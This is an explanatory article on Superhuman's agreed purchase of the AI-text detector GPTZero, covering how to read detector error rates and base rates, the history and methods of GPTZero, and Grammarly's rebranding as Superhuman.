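# Superhuman's acquisition of GPTZero, the AI-text detection service

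## The deal in brief, and how to read a detector's error rates

On 23 June 2026 Superhuman, the San Francisco software company behind the writing assistant Grammarly, announced that it had agreed to buy GPTZero, a New York start-up best known for a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a given text. The companies did not disclose the price. Superhuman justified the purchase by the public's need to recognise AI-generated text, but Engadget's *Superhuman has acquired AI authenticity service GPTZero* notes that the company also encourages people to generate such text. The Next Web's *A Princeton grad’s $30M AI detector is selling to Superhuman* opens with the same irony, since Superhuman's biggest product helps people write with AI and GPTZero made its name by catching AI writing. Superhuman replies that both writers and readers want to know where a text came from. How reliably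 GPTZero can tell them depends on how often its detector is wrong, and the error rates that companies publish are easy to misread.

### Who the buyer is

Until 2025, "Superhuman" meant an email app. Grammarly agreed to buy the app that summer, and Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised the sellers, announced its part in the sale in July. Grammarly took the app's name for the whole company on 29 October, according to SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly transforms into AI-enabled productivity suite with Superhuman rebrand* (2025). Grammarly (2025) gave the product names in its own announcement. The writing assistant is still called Grammarly, the email app is now Superhuman Mail, and Coda, a workspace for shared documents, kept its name. A new AI assistant that runs inside other apps and websites is called Superhuman Go. "Superhuman" by itself now means the company, which plans to put GPTZero's tools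 in Superhuman Go.

Some coverage missed the change. *Superhuman Acquires AI Detector GPTZero in Odd Pairing* (Torres, 2026) introduced the buyer as an email assistant and said it had developed its existing detection feature "with Grammarly", as though Grammarly were an outside partner. *AI寫作攻防戰升級！電郵服務Superhuman收購偵測工具GPTZero* (楊, 2026) explained the Grammarly connection in the article, but its Chinese headline called the buyer an email service.

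The slip matters because the former Grammarly already sold its own AI detector, alongside software that writes, so it was buying a competitor. An email company would have been entering a new business. Email is still part of the plans. GPTZero wrote that its users had long asked for detection in their inboxes, and that Superhuman could supply an email audience in the millions. But Superhuman Mail is only one of the buyer's products.

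Reports also differed on whether the acquisition was complete. The two companies announced only an agreement that day. Superhuman wrote that it had "agreed to acquire" GPTZero, and in a companion post wrote of its "intent" to do so. Engadget wrote that the company "has acquired" GPTZero, and so did BetaKit's *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero*.

### What a detector estimates

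An AI detector is software that estimates, from a text alone, whether a language model wrote it. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, trained on enormous quantities of text to produce prose. Superhuman describes the usual way to build a detector in the Q&A attached to its press release. Developers show a machine-learning program many texts by people and many by AI, and the program learns differences in structure, phrasing and predictability. It then scores how closely a new text resembles the AI examples. Because developers train their detectors on different texts, one may flag a sentence that another does not.

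The score is evidence of resemblance, and there is a mathematical reason why it cannot amount to proof. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets it out with a deliberately unrealistic picture. Suppose that every essay comes out of one of two lotteries, one human and one AI. The human lottery produces a particular essay x with probability H(x), and the AI lottery produces the same essay with probability A(x). Now give the detector every advantage: it knows both lotteries perfectly, and half of all essays come from each. Its best policy is to name whichever lottery was more likely to produce the essay at hand. It will still be wrong each time the less likely lottery happened to produce it. Added up over all possible essays, the smallest average error that any detector can reach is

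½ × Σ min{H(x), A(x)}

The sum is the overlap between human and AI writing. If the overlap were 10%, no detector's error rate could average below 5%. The error could reach zero only if an AI could never produce any text that a person might write, which is very hard to believe for ordinary prose.

Detectors may still work. The overlap may be small, and a longer text can shrink it, since more words may carry more evidence. The formula limits what a detector can learn from the words alone. It doesn't cover other evidence, such as a log of how someone typed and edited the document.

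In practice, much of the trouble comes from what people conclude from the score. A teacher who reports a student because of a high score has made several inferences: that the text resembles AI output, that an AI produced it, that the student used AI, and that the student broke the rules. Schnell points out that each inference needs its own evidence or assumptions. For instance, the student may have used a grammar tool that the course allows. The University of Minnesota's *What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors* similarly advises teaching staff that detectors, including GPTZero, estimate a likelihood and cannot prove AI authorship.

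GPTZero explains that a score of "100% AI" expresses the detector's confidence in its verdict on the document as a whole, which readers may mistake for a claim that AI wrote every sentence. The company tells programmers in *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?* that a score of 90% means the detector is right 90% of the time "on similar documents". The word "similar" matters because percentages tuned on a collection that is half human and half AI may not hold in a classroom where only a few students use AI.

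### Two ways of being wrong

Someone has to choose a threshold score above which the detector flags a text as AI. The detector can then make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a human text as AI, which is a false positive, or pass an AI text as human, which is a false negative.

The rates that companies and researchers quote come from these counts. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags. Recall, which statisticians also call sensitivity, is the share of AI-written texts that it correctly flags, so a detector with a recall of 90% misses one AI text in ten. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but causes the detector to miss more AI text. A false positive rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a detector's quality, since a program that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero.

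Both rates also assume that every text is either human or AI, but a good deal of writing is mixed text, partly human and partly AI. Schnell describes one writer who drafts an essay and asks a model to correct the grammar, another who accepts an outline from a model but writes every sentence, and a third who rebuilds each paragraph of a model's draft. Whether any of these essays is "AI-written" depends on what the reader wanted to forbid. Since January 2024, GPTZero has classified texts as entirely human, entirely AI, or a mix of the two.

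The third class makes error rates ambiguous, because a "mixed" label on a human-written text may or may not be counted as a false positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT's release and found a higher false positive rate when "mixed" labels counted as flags. A student facing a hearing over a "mixed" result would surely count it as a false positive. The rate can also change when GPTZero updates its software, and the company complains that even academic papers often treat detectors as if they never changed. A usable error rate therefore specifies the detector's version and which labels counted as flags.

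### How often a flag is wrong

Testers measure a detector's recall and false positive rate on texts whose origin they know. A teacher has a flagged essay of unknown origin and wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. Calculating that requires both rates and the base rate, which is the share of AI-written texts among all the texts the detector checks.

If a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% checks 1,000 essays, 100 written by AI and 900 by students, it flags 90 of the AI essays and 9 of the student essays. So 9 of its 99 flags, or 1 in 11, are wrong. About 91% of the flags are correct, though many people would take a 1% false positive rate to mean that 99% are.

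If the false positive rate is 0.1%, the detector flags about one human essay instead of nine, and only about 1 flag in 100 is wrong.

If the same 1% detector is used on a class where AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, it flags 9 of those 10 and about 10 of the 990 human essays. More than half of the essays it flags were therefore written by humans.

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | False positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
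|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 0.9 | about 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | just over half |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 0.99 | about 1 in 10 |

In the class with 10 AI essays, a flag from a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate is about as trustworthy as a flag from a detector with a 1% rate in the class with 100. The tenfold reduction in the false positive rate only offsets the tenfold drop in the base rate.

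The odds that a flag is right equal recall divided by the false positive rate, multiplied by the ratio of AI texts to human texts. For the first class, that is 90 times 1/9, or 10 to 1. For the class with 10 AI essays, it is 90 times 1/99, slightly worse than even. Schnell makes the same point with a weaker imaginary detector that has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Its flags are right about 16% of the time when AI wrote 1% of the essays, and 95% of the time when AI wrote half of them.

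Superhuman's plans make the base rate matter outside classrooms too. The company says demand for detectors has spread from schools to recruiting, publishing and legal work, and it wants GPTZero's tools to work wherever Superhuman Go does, which by its count is a million apps and websites. The share of AI text probably differs between job applications, a law firm's files and a private inbox, and often nobody knows what it is. Published figures vary widely even for the web as a whole. Superhuman's announcement put the AI share of articles on the internet at 50%, while BetaKit, reporting the same deal, found GPTZero's public tracker showing 16% for internet content. The two figures may well measure different things. At a 50% share, the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be wrong in about 1 flag in 91, and at 16% it would be wrong in about 1 in 18.

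Superhuman advertises a false positive rate below 1% for GPTZero across 20 languages. If that rate holds where someone uses the detector, it will wrongly flag fewer than 10 of every 1,000 human-written texts on average. The rate alone is not enough to work out the chance that a particular flag is right.

The false positive rate also doesn't give one person's risk over time, because people hand in more than one piece of work. Suppose a student writes 20 essays in a year without any AI, and the detector has a 1% chance of flagging each. If the errors fell at random, the student would have an 18% chance of at least one false accusation. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 2%. Errors probably don't fall at random, since a detector that mistakes someone's style for a machine's once is likely to do so again. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but those students would be flagged several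 times, and a teacher may take the repetition as confirmation that they used AI.

A teacher with a doubtful flag can collect evidence that the essay does not contain. Schnell suggests asking the student why they chose a particular example, where a quotation came from, or whether the argument still holds under a new assumption. The answers can be misleading too, since some people who wrote the whole essay themselves explain their work badly under pressure. But unlike the detector, which has only the finished essay, the teacher can follow a puzzling answer with another question.

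## January 2023 to early 2026: GPTZero grows from a student project into a trained detector

Edward Tian wrote the first version of GPTZero in three days during his final year at Princeton University, where he was majoring in computer science and minoring in journalism. Tian, then 22, had spent the autumn of 2022 at the university's Natural Language Processing Lab, where, according to Michigan Public's *This 22-year-old is trying to save us from ChatGPT* (2023), he researched ways to detect text written by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November, and Tian wrote the detector at home in Toronto over the winter break. He used GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on GPT-3, to help write it.

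Tian released GPTZero on 2 January 2023 and expected a few dozen people to try it. Bowman (2023) reported in *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote* that more than 30,000 people tried it within a week and that the app crashed. Streamlit, the free platform that hosted it, gave it more memory. The South China Morning Post soon published a higher count of 80,000, citing Tian. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, a post on the company's blog, Tian claims half a million users in the first week.

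Accounts also differ on whether GPTZero was a thesis project. The Daily Princetonian's *Edward Tian ’23 creates GPTZero, software to detect plagiarism* reported in January 2023 that Tian was writing his thesis on AI detection and already had some of the technology on his laptop. But it said he coded the app in a Toronto coffee shop because he had free time. Later that year the newspaper wrote that he had created it "out of his senior thesis work". Both accounts can be true if the thesis supplied the method and the app was a side project. According to a company press release, he created GPTZero in his dorm room.

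Sources also differ on the starting year. The investment database Preqin lists 2023 as the company's founding year, while GPTZero's technology page dates its work on reducing bias to 2022. The app went online only in January 2023, so that year fits the company better, and 2022 fits only Tian's research.

Alex Cui, a friend of Tian's from high school in Toronto, joined within weeks and became chief technology officer. GPTZero (2023) announced that he had dropped out of a PhD, but University of Toronto's *Finding ChatGPT* describes him as a master's student who finished his degree that June, after work on self-driving trucks. As an undergraduate in 2017, he had helped build Open Mind, a browser extension meant to counter fake news, which got him onto national television. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet*, that the Open Mind team then waited far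 too long to release a bigger product. When GPTZero took off, he wanted to launch something at once.

### How the first version worked

The first GPTZero relied on two measurements, which Tian called perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity is a standard quantity in language research. A language model writes by giving a probability to every word that could come next. Run over a finished text, the same model gives a probability for each word that the writer actually chose. Perplexity boils these probabilities down to one number:

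Perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of words, and p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to word i given all the words before it. The negative logarithm of this probability is small for a likely word and large for an unlikely one. The formula averages these values over the text, and the exponential then undoes the logarithm. Real models work with tokens, which may be pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.

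Take the sentence "I'd like a cup of coffee", with invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I'd | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| a | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| cup | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| coffee | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to about 11.7, or an average of 1.96 across the six words. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, about 7, which means that the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among seven equally likely options. If "coffee" is changed to "thunder", with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the negative logarithm for that word is 11.5 and the perplexity of the whole sentence rises to about 43.

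GPTZero treated high perplexity as a sign of a human author. Tian cautions that there is no absolute scale, but his rule of thumb is that a text with a perplexity above 85 is more likely than not to be human. That threshold does not apply to another company's detector, because a different language model would give the same words different probabilities. It is also of little use on a single sentence, where one odd word can change the result as much as "thunder" did. Over hundreds of words, the effects of odd words tend to average out.

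Burstiness measures how much the perplexity varies over a document. Tian reasoned that people vary their sentences, partly because short-term memory discourages them from writing similar things twice, whereas a model applies the same rule to each next word and so produces more uniform prose. The company gave no formula for burstiness, but one natural way to calculate it is to take the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities. Suppose one document has four sentences with perplexities of 28, 32, 30 and 30, and another has four with perplexities of 10, 60, 15 and 35. Both average 30, but the standard deviation is 1.4 for the first document and about 20 for the second, so the first looks more like AI writing.

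This also allowed for the occasional predictable sentence, since a person may easily write one line that a model could have written, but fewer people write a whole page that predictable.

Tian recalls in *Schools Out* that the first text he tested was a *New Yorker* essay by John McPhee, who had taught him writing at Princeton. In a demonstration video, he showed the app distinguishing a *New Yorker* story from a LinkedIn post written by ChatGPT. These were easy cases because a celebrated stylist's prose in a literary magazine is about as unpredictable as human writing gets.

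### Why plain writing looked like AI

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is and doesn't directly identify who wrote it. Plenty of human writing is predictable. Language models learn from human text, so the phrases they rate as most likely are often the ones people use most. The coffee sentence above scores 7 whether a person or a program wrote it. Illinois State University's *Why Don't AI Detectors Work?* uses nearly the same phrase to explain the problem to the university's teaching staff.

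The best-known false positive was the US Constitution. In a July 2023 Ars Technica article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Tian explained that the document appears repeatedly in language models' training data, so the models learn to generate similar text. A student's essay doesn't appear repeatedly in that data, but it can still score low if it uses common words and stock constructions, as lab reports and timed exam answers often do.

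Detectors were especially likely to mistake the work of second-language writers for AI text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays, but their false positive rate on the TOEFL essays averaged 61%. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

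All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 20% of the essays. With an average false positive rate of 61%, they would have done so on only about 3%, or roughly three essays, if their mistakes had been independent. Because the detectors tended to fail on the same essays, a teacher who checked one detector's verdict with another would have gained less confirmation than it seemed.

GPTZero was one of the seven, according to The Daily Princetonian, but 61% is the average for the group, and GPTZero's own figure may have been lower. Besides the writers' first language, the two sets of essays differed in their tasks and sources. One set came from a Chinese internet forum and the other from an American essay-scoring competition. Even so, the link with perplexity suggests that the method itself contributed to the errors, and the first version of GPTZero used that method.

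A professor at the University of California, Davis, accused a student, William Quarterman, of using ChatGPT on a history exam and cited GPTZero in support, according to *How Does a Tool That Detects Cheating With ChatGPT Grapple* (Mollenkamp, 2023). Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI* adds that the exam was a take-home midterm and that Quarterman learned of the accusation when he logged on to check his grade and found a zero. The university cleared him after he produced the log of changes to his Google Doc, which showed the exam being written, evidence the detector did not have.

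GPTZero responded with a partial concession, writing in *5 steps towards responsible AI detection* that it did not believe any detection tool was perfect. The plans it listed there included work on bias against non-native writers, confidence scores and safeguards against false positives. It also began work on a tool for students to record their own writing. Tian told The Daily Princetonian that the company was "very conservative on the false positive side" and had tuned its model to be 99% accurate on a test dataset. But a single accuracy figure combines false positives with missed AI text, so a student like Quarterman could not learn from it how often GPTZero flagged human work. Meanwhile, the University of Toronto, where Cui had just graduated, was discouraging its teaching staff from using any AI detector.

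### From a free app to a funded company

In January 2023, venture capitalists were contacting Tian, and *The Daily Princetonian* reported that he had decided not to sell the software. He had already accepted a fellowship with the visual investigations team at *The New York Times* when the app became popular, and he told Lichtenberg that he never wanted to be a founder.

By May he had a company with $3.5 million in seed funding. The venture firms Uncork Capital and Neo invested, as did Jack Altman, brother of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI. Mark Thompson, a former chief executive of The New York Times, and Tom Glocer, a former chief executive of Reuters, also invested. They had seen a demonstration of a browser extension for checking text on the web. The company had ten employees at the time, according to Fast Company Middle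 East.

Schools remained the main audience. In October 2023 GPTZero announced a partnership with the American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest teachers' union in the United States. CBS News' *American Federation of Teachers partners with AI identification platform, GPTZero* reported that the union was paying for access to detection and certification tools beyond the free versions. The union promised unlimited use for a school year to the first 15,000 teachers who registered, according to its *AFT Partners with NewsGuard and GPTZero to Support Educators Navigating AI*. The offer covered less than 1% of the union's 1.8 million members, but the partnership gave a 15-person start-up the endorsement of a national union. Tian used the announcement to argue that schools should stop treating AI use as plagiarism. He hoped teachers and students would discuss it openly instead.

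GPTZero next raised a $10 million Series A in June 2024, led by the venture firm Footwork, with participation from Reach Capital, Alt Capital and several earlier backers. McKay wrote in *GPTZero Raises $10 Million in Series A Funding for Responsible AI Adoption* that the company had been profitable for several months and that its annual recurring revenue (current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate) had grown by 500% in six months. Without the starting figure, readers can't tell from that percentage how large the business was. In GPTZero's announcement (2024), Footwork's Nikhil Basu Trivedi praised the start-up for building "an independent layer to measure and preserve authentic content on the internet". Two years later, GPTZero agreed to join Superhuman, which sells AI writing software.

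GPTZero reported 1.2 million users in May 2023, and McKay gave a figure of 4 million for June 2024. By October 2026, Lichtenberg put the number of registered users above 20 million. That number includes people who tried the service once and never returned, so regular use may have grown more slowly. The two funding rounds account for all of the $13.5 million the company had raised by the time of the sale.

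### What replaced perplexity

While it was raising this money, GPTZero replaced the method that had made it famous. According to an update at the top of Tian's post, the company switched in autumn 2023 to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers of adjustable numbers. The change was probably gradual, because the older text of the same post lists perplexity and burstiness as one of seven "indicators" in the upgraded detector, alongside a deep-learning component.

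GPTZero's help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* still described both measures as part of the detector in a version dated September 2025. By July 2026, GPTZero had added a notice that it had dropped them in autumn 2023. For about two years, a student who looked up why their work was flagged could find an outdated explanation.

The new approach trains a neural network on millions of documents labeled "human" or "AI". For each document, the network produces a probability for each label, a formula measures how far these probabilities are from the correct label, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. The network learns the patterns that best separate the two labels, so developers don't have to specify in advance that predictable prose suggests AI.

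If the collection includes many plain essays labeled "human", the network can learn that plainness alone is a poor sign of AI, which can help writers with a plain style. GPTZero lists several steps of this kind on its technology page. It added representative data, tagged educational texts in training, and built a separate classifier to predict whether a text's writer is likely to be using a second language. The detector receives this prediction before it gives a verdict, so the protection depends partly on the prediction being right. The network can only learn from the writing its developers collected, so it may still make unexpected errors on other kinds of writing.

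### How the detector reaches a verdict

The fullest description of the trained detector is in *GPTZero*, a technical paper by Adam, Cui and colleagues from February 2026. Seven of its ten authors, including Tian and Cui, list GPTZero as their affiliation, and the other three contributed while working there. The paper is therefore the company's account of its own product. It explains the overall design, but the company keeps the network's architecture and main settings secret.

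GPTZero's training database holds about 28.5 million documents, including 16 million news texts, 8 million web articles, 2.8 million encyclopedia texts and 1.25 million academic texts. Student essays number 234,000, less than 1% of the total, although the company can give some kinds of text more weight during training. The human and AI texts come partly from public collections, and the company generates more AI texts with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

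A detector trained on carelessly prepared data can learn to rely on differences unrelated to whether a human or an AI wrote the text. In one collection of scientific papers, the human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts had normal capitals and spacing. A network trained on them could score well by checking for capital letters, but would then mistake any properly typed human paper for AI writing. GPTZero looks for such differences with statistical checks and by hand. It also groups documents whose verdicts users dispute, to find which kinds of writing it should collect more of.

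The network has a hierarchical design. It first sorts a document into one of GPTZero's three classes, human, AI or mixed. If the document is classed as AI, the network then assigns one of three narrower classes. "Pure AI" is text straight from a model, "AI paraphrased" is AI text that an AI has reworded, and "polished" is a human draft that a model has improved. When the narrower class is uncertain, the detector can fall back on the broader one, which is more reliable because it has more training examples.

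Adam and colleagues classify "polished" text, meaning a human draft with AI corrections, as a type of AI text, though many people would call it mixed. To create some of their training examples, they asked a model simply to improve the spelling and grammar, which Superhuman's best-known product also does. They discarded examples in which the model changed too few or too many characters. In a test on 4,631 polished texts, the detector labelled 4,175, or 90%, as polished, 247 as AI, 205 as human and 4 as mixed. A student who came up with every idea and wrote most of the sentences could therefore have their work classified as a type of AI text after a heavy grammar check, even in a course that allows one.

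**Document and sentence scores.** The network scores the whole document and every sentence in it at the same time. For the document it gives three probabilities, one each for human, AI and mixed. For each sentence it gives only a probability of AI, because the authors found no clear definition of a mixed sentence. During training, one formula combines the errors on both tasks:

L = L_d + α × L_s

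L_d is the error on the document, L_s is the error on the sentences, and α sets how much the sentence error counts. Both errors again use the negative logarithm, this time of the probability the network gave to the correct label. Suppose an AI-written document has two sentences. The network gives the document a 70% probability of being AI, an error of 0.36, and gives the sentences 90% and 80%, an average error of 0.16. With an invented α of 0.5, the total is 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44. Training adjusts the network to lower this total across the whole collection.

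Separate scores for human, AI and mixed text remove an ambiguity in older detectors. With only two classes, a result of 50% AI could mean either high confidence that AI wrote half the text or complete uncertainty about who wrote it. With three classes, high confidence in "mixed" indicates shared authorship, while low confidence in every class indicates uncertainty. The paper compares this approach with two versions of the network trained without a mixed class. All three did about equally well on purely human and purely AI documents, but the one with the mixed class did better when the test included mixed documents.

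To reduce false positives, the company then adjusts the document's probabilities before users see them. If the evidence for AI or mixed is weak, the adjustment changes the result to human, which also lets more AI text pass as human. Adam and colleagues justify this because a false accusation can do harm and most users never set a threshold of their own. They also wanted the stated confidence to match the detector's actual accuracy more closely, but it improved only slightly. On 27,000 documents, the average gap between the two fell from 7.4 to 7.0 percentage points.

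**Confidence levels.** GPTZero labels each verdict highly confident, moderately confident or uncertain. The company has published two different error rates for high-confidence verdicts. Adam, in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, puts the average below 1% on a varied internal test set, while a GPTZero help page puts it below 2%. The help page also gives error rates of around 10% for moderate confidence and 14% or more for uncertain results. These are averages, and Adam notes that some kinds of document will have a higher rate.

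Adam also advises against punishing anyone over a single scan and suggests collecting a history of scans as stronger evidence. A history helps much less when the detector repeatedly misclassifies the same student's writing because of its style.

A feature called Deep Scan is meant to explain the verdict by scoring each sentence on how much it raises or lowers the estimated probability that AI wrote the document. On 100 test documents, removing the highest-scoring sentences reduced that probability. The highlighting could mislead teachers, because it marks the sentences that moved the detector's score, and a person may have written them.

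### Training against evasion

Some people run AI text through a humanizer, a tool that rewords it to read like human writing, often to avoid detection. GPTZero automatically tests its detector against such attempts, a practice known as red teaming. The company sorts the threats into four tiers by severity, produces altered AI texts for each tier, and adds them to the training data.

Adam and colleagues tested GPTZero on 1,000 altered AI texts, and it caught 93.5% of them. Two competing commercial detectors, Originality and Pangram, caught 57.3% and 49.7%. Elsewhere in the paper, Adam and colleagues call the humanizers they tested "ineffective" against GPTZero, which is too strong because about 65 of the 1,000 texts got through.

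It is also unclear which version produced the score. *Detecting AI-Humanized Text*, a company post by Thomas, reports the same 93.5% for GPTZero and 57.3% for Originality but attributes GPTZero's result to version 3.15b, while the paper's main English results come from version 4.1b. The test contained only AI texts, so it can't show whether the training raised the false positive rate. The paper acknowledges that training against evasion can reduce a detector's accuracy on ordinary documents.

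### What the company measured

The main test of version 4.1b on ordinary text covered five kinds of English writing. For each kind, it used 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts, with the AI texts split equally among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. A separate test of an older version, 3.7m, used 1,100 human and 1,100 AI texts in 24 languages. Nearly 15% of the texts people submit to GPTZero are not in English.

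Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly. Since half the texts in each set are human, it is simply the average of recall and the share of human texts that pass. That makes it possible to work out the false positive rate from the two published figures, give or take a rounding error of about 0.2 points:

| Test set | Version | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate implied |
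|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 4.1b | 99.4% | 99.2% | about 0.4% |
| Creative writing | 4.1b | 98.7% | 97.4% | about 0 |
| Essays | 4.1b | 99.8% | 99.7% | about 0.1% |
| Peer reviews of papers | 4.1b | 99.9% | 99.7% | about 0 |
| Product reviews | 4.1b | 99.2% | 98.3% | about 0 |
| 24 languages | 3.7m | 98.8% | 97.6% | about 0 |

On these figures, GPTZero was much more accurate than the detectors of 2023. Adam and colleagues write that no other detector they tested kept its false positive rate below 1% in all five English sets while catching more than 97% of the AI text. That is correct, but by the same calculation Pangram's false positive rate was 0.2% or less in every set, so a student faced nearly the same risk of a false accusation from either detector. Pangram's weakness in this test was that it missed some AI text, up to 13% of the scientific abstracts.

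A rate of "about 0" is also uncertain, because a detector that makes no mistakes on 1,000 human texts could still, by ordinary statistical standards, have a true false positive rate of up to 0.3%. The language test had only about 46 human texts per language on average, 1,100 in total, and a clean result on 46 texts is compatible with a true rate of around 6%. The test supports the claim that GPTZero works across many languages taken together, but it can't establish a low false positive rate in any particular one.

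The paper also describes its test data inconsistently. Its main text describes the sets of 2,000 recent documents, but the appendix it cites for details describes smaller sets, including 200 essays and 500 abstracts, with AI text from much older models. If the scores came from the sets in the appendix, they would be weak evidence of how well GPTZero detects text from the models people used in 2026.

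The paper warns that results on texts similar to the training data are "overly optimistic" and can hide large differences between detectors on unfamiliar writing. It adds that researchers and companies choose their own test sets, which invites cherry-picking, and calls for a public benchmark that is updated as new models appear. By 2025, outside researchers had begun testing GPTZero on their own test sets.

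## 2024 to early 2026: Grammarly becomes Superhuman and sells both AI writing and AI detection

While GPTZero was retraining its detector, Grammarly, its future buyer, was becoming a much broader software company. Grammarly was founded in 2009 and was known for most of its history for an assistant that corrected people's writing inside other companies' apps. Between December 2024 and February 2026, it agreed to buy a document workspace, an email app and a spreadsheet company. It also sold both AI tools for producing text and tools for checking where text came from.

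### Three acquisitions and a billion dollars

By late 2024 Grammarly's assistant worked in about 500,000 apps and websites, nearly all of them owned by other companies. That December Grammarly (2024) announced that it would buy Coda, whose workspace would give customers one place to write with AI from start to finish. Shishir Mehrotra, Coda's co-founder and chief executive and a former product chief at YouTube, would replace Rahul Roy-Chowdhury as Grammarly's chief executive. Roy-Chowdhury kept a seat on the board, according to Bloomberg's *Grammarly Acquires Startup Coda, Bringing Mehrotra as New CEO* (2024). The companies did not disclose the price. Investors had valued Coda at $1.4 billion in 2021, compared with $13 billion for Grammarly.

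In May 2025 the venture firm General Catalyst provided $1 billion, which Grammarly (2025) planned to spend on sales, marketing and further acquisitions. General Catalyst received no shares in return. Grammarly will instead repay the capital plus a share of the revenue the money helps it earn, up to a cap, according to Outlook Business' *Grammarly Secures $1 Billion in Non-Dilutive Capital from General Catalyst*.

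Suppose Grammarly spends $100 million of the fund's money on advertising, and the customers it wins pay $180 million over the following years. If General Catalyst were entitled to 10% of those payments, capped at $15 million (both figures are invented), it would get back its $100 million plus $15 million, instead of the $18 million it would get without the cap. If the customers paid only $50 million, the extra payment would be $5 million. The existing shareholders keep full ownership of the company either way.

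Grammarly sold no shares in the deal, so it didn't need a new valuation. The Recursive's *Grammarly, Rewritten* points out that the $13 billion valuation was left unchanged. That figure dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

Grammarly acquired the email app Superhuman in July. SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly acquires email client developer Superhuman* (2025) suggested that General Catalyst's cash had probably made the purchase easier to finance. The app brought in about $35 million a year, roughly 5% of Grammarly's revenue, and came with more than 100 employees, according to Entrepreneur India's *Grammarly Acquires Superhuman to Bolster AI Productivity Suite*. Mehrotra told the magazine that email was essential to any office suite because many professionals spend close to three hours a day on it. By the end of October, the whole company had taken the app's name.

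Grammarly introduced the assistant Superhuman Go along with its new name. It described Go as a coordinator of "agents", programs that carry out tasks for a user. For instance, while someone answers a customer's email, Go can fetch the customer's account details and recent complaints. Other companies can supply agents too, so Go could already incorporate a detector built elsewhere.

In February 2026 the company agreed to buy Rows, which connected spreadsheets to live business data. In *Rows will be joining Superhuman*, founders Ayres Pereira and Schulz (2026) counted more than 2.2 million users since starting the company in 2017. Superhuman wanted the Porto-based team to improve how Coda handles data, but it did not want the product. Fla reported in *Superhuman acquires Rows, sunset of Rows.com set for May 2026* that Rows would shut down by the end of May. Coda and the email app had stayed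 on sale after they were bought, so a company joining Superhuman could expect its product to be either kept or shut down.

### Revenue and users

The company is private and publishes few figures. In *Why Grammarly bought Superhuman*, the research firm Sacra put the company's annual recurring revenue at $650 million in 2024. Most of the other figures come from the company itself.

| Date | Figure | Source |
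|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $650 million in annual recurring revenue | Sacra, an outside estimate |
| December 2024 | More than 40 million daily users and 50,000 organisations | Grammarly |
| May 2025 | More than $700 million in annual revenue and 40 million daily users | Grammarly |
| October 2025 | More than 40 million users, 50,000 organisations and 3,000 educational institutions | Grammarly |
| June 2026 | More than $700 million in annual revenue, about a third of it from education | The Next Web |
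| June 2026 | 40 million daily users | Superhuman |

The user figure did not change in eighteen months, and the revenue figure did not change in the last thirteen. Both are round numbers preceded by "more than", which can hide growth, but the company has not shown any. The number of apps and websites it claims to work in doubled to a million during 2025, but that number measures where people could use the software, not how much they use it.

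Education's one-third share of the $700 million comes to about $230 million a year, so students and colleges were a large part of the business well before Superhuman bid for GPTZero. They are also the customers most worried about AI-written work.

### Writing with AI and checking for it

Grammarly's assistant brainstorms, outlines, drafts and tightens passages in one click, and a separate tool paraphrases essays, emails and articles. Superhuman Mail drafts replies. Grammarly also offers a humanizer. Grammarly's *Are AI Detection Tools Accurate or Reliable?* presents it as a way to refine tone and improve clarity, and advises people who start from AI text to rework the ideas themselves. The Next Web says the humanizer is meant to make AI output read as though a person wrote it.

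The company's own AI detector cuts a document into sections and compares each with patterns common in AI writing. According to Grammarly's *AI Detector*, the percentage it reports estimates how much of the text appears to come from an AI. A score of 60% therefore means about three-fifths of the text looks like AI writing, whereas 60% from GPTZero means fairly low confidence in its verdict. Anyone who sees both scores in one product will need to know this difference to read them correctly.

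Grammarly publishes much less than GPTZero about how it trained its detector. The same web page gives the size of the training collection as "hundreds of thousands" of texts in one answer and "tens of thousands" in another. Both figures are far below GPTZero's 28.5 million, though a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better detector. Grammarly's description is also too vague to show which kinds of writing its detector learned from. The company acknowledges the risk of bias against second-language writers and warns against relying on a score alone.

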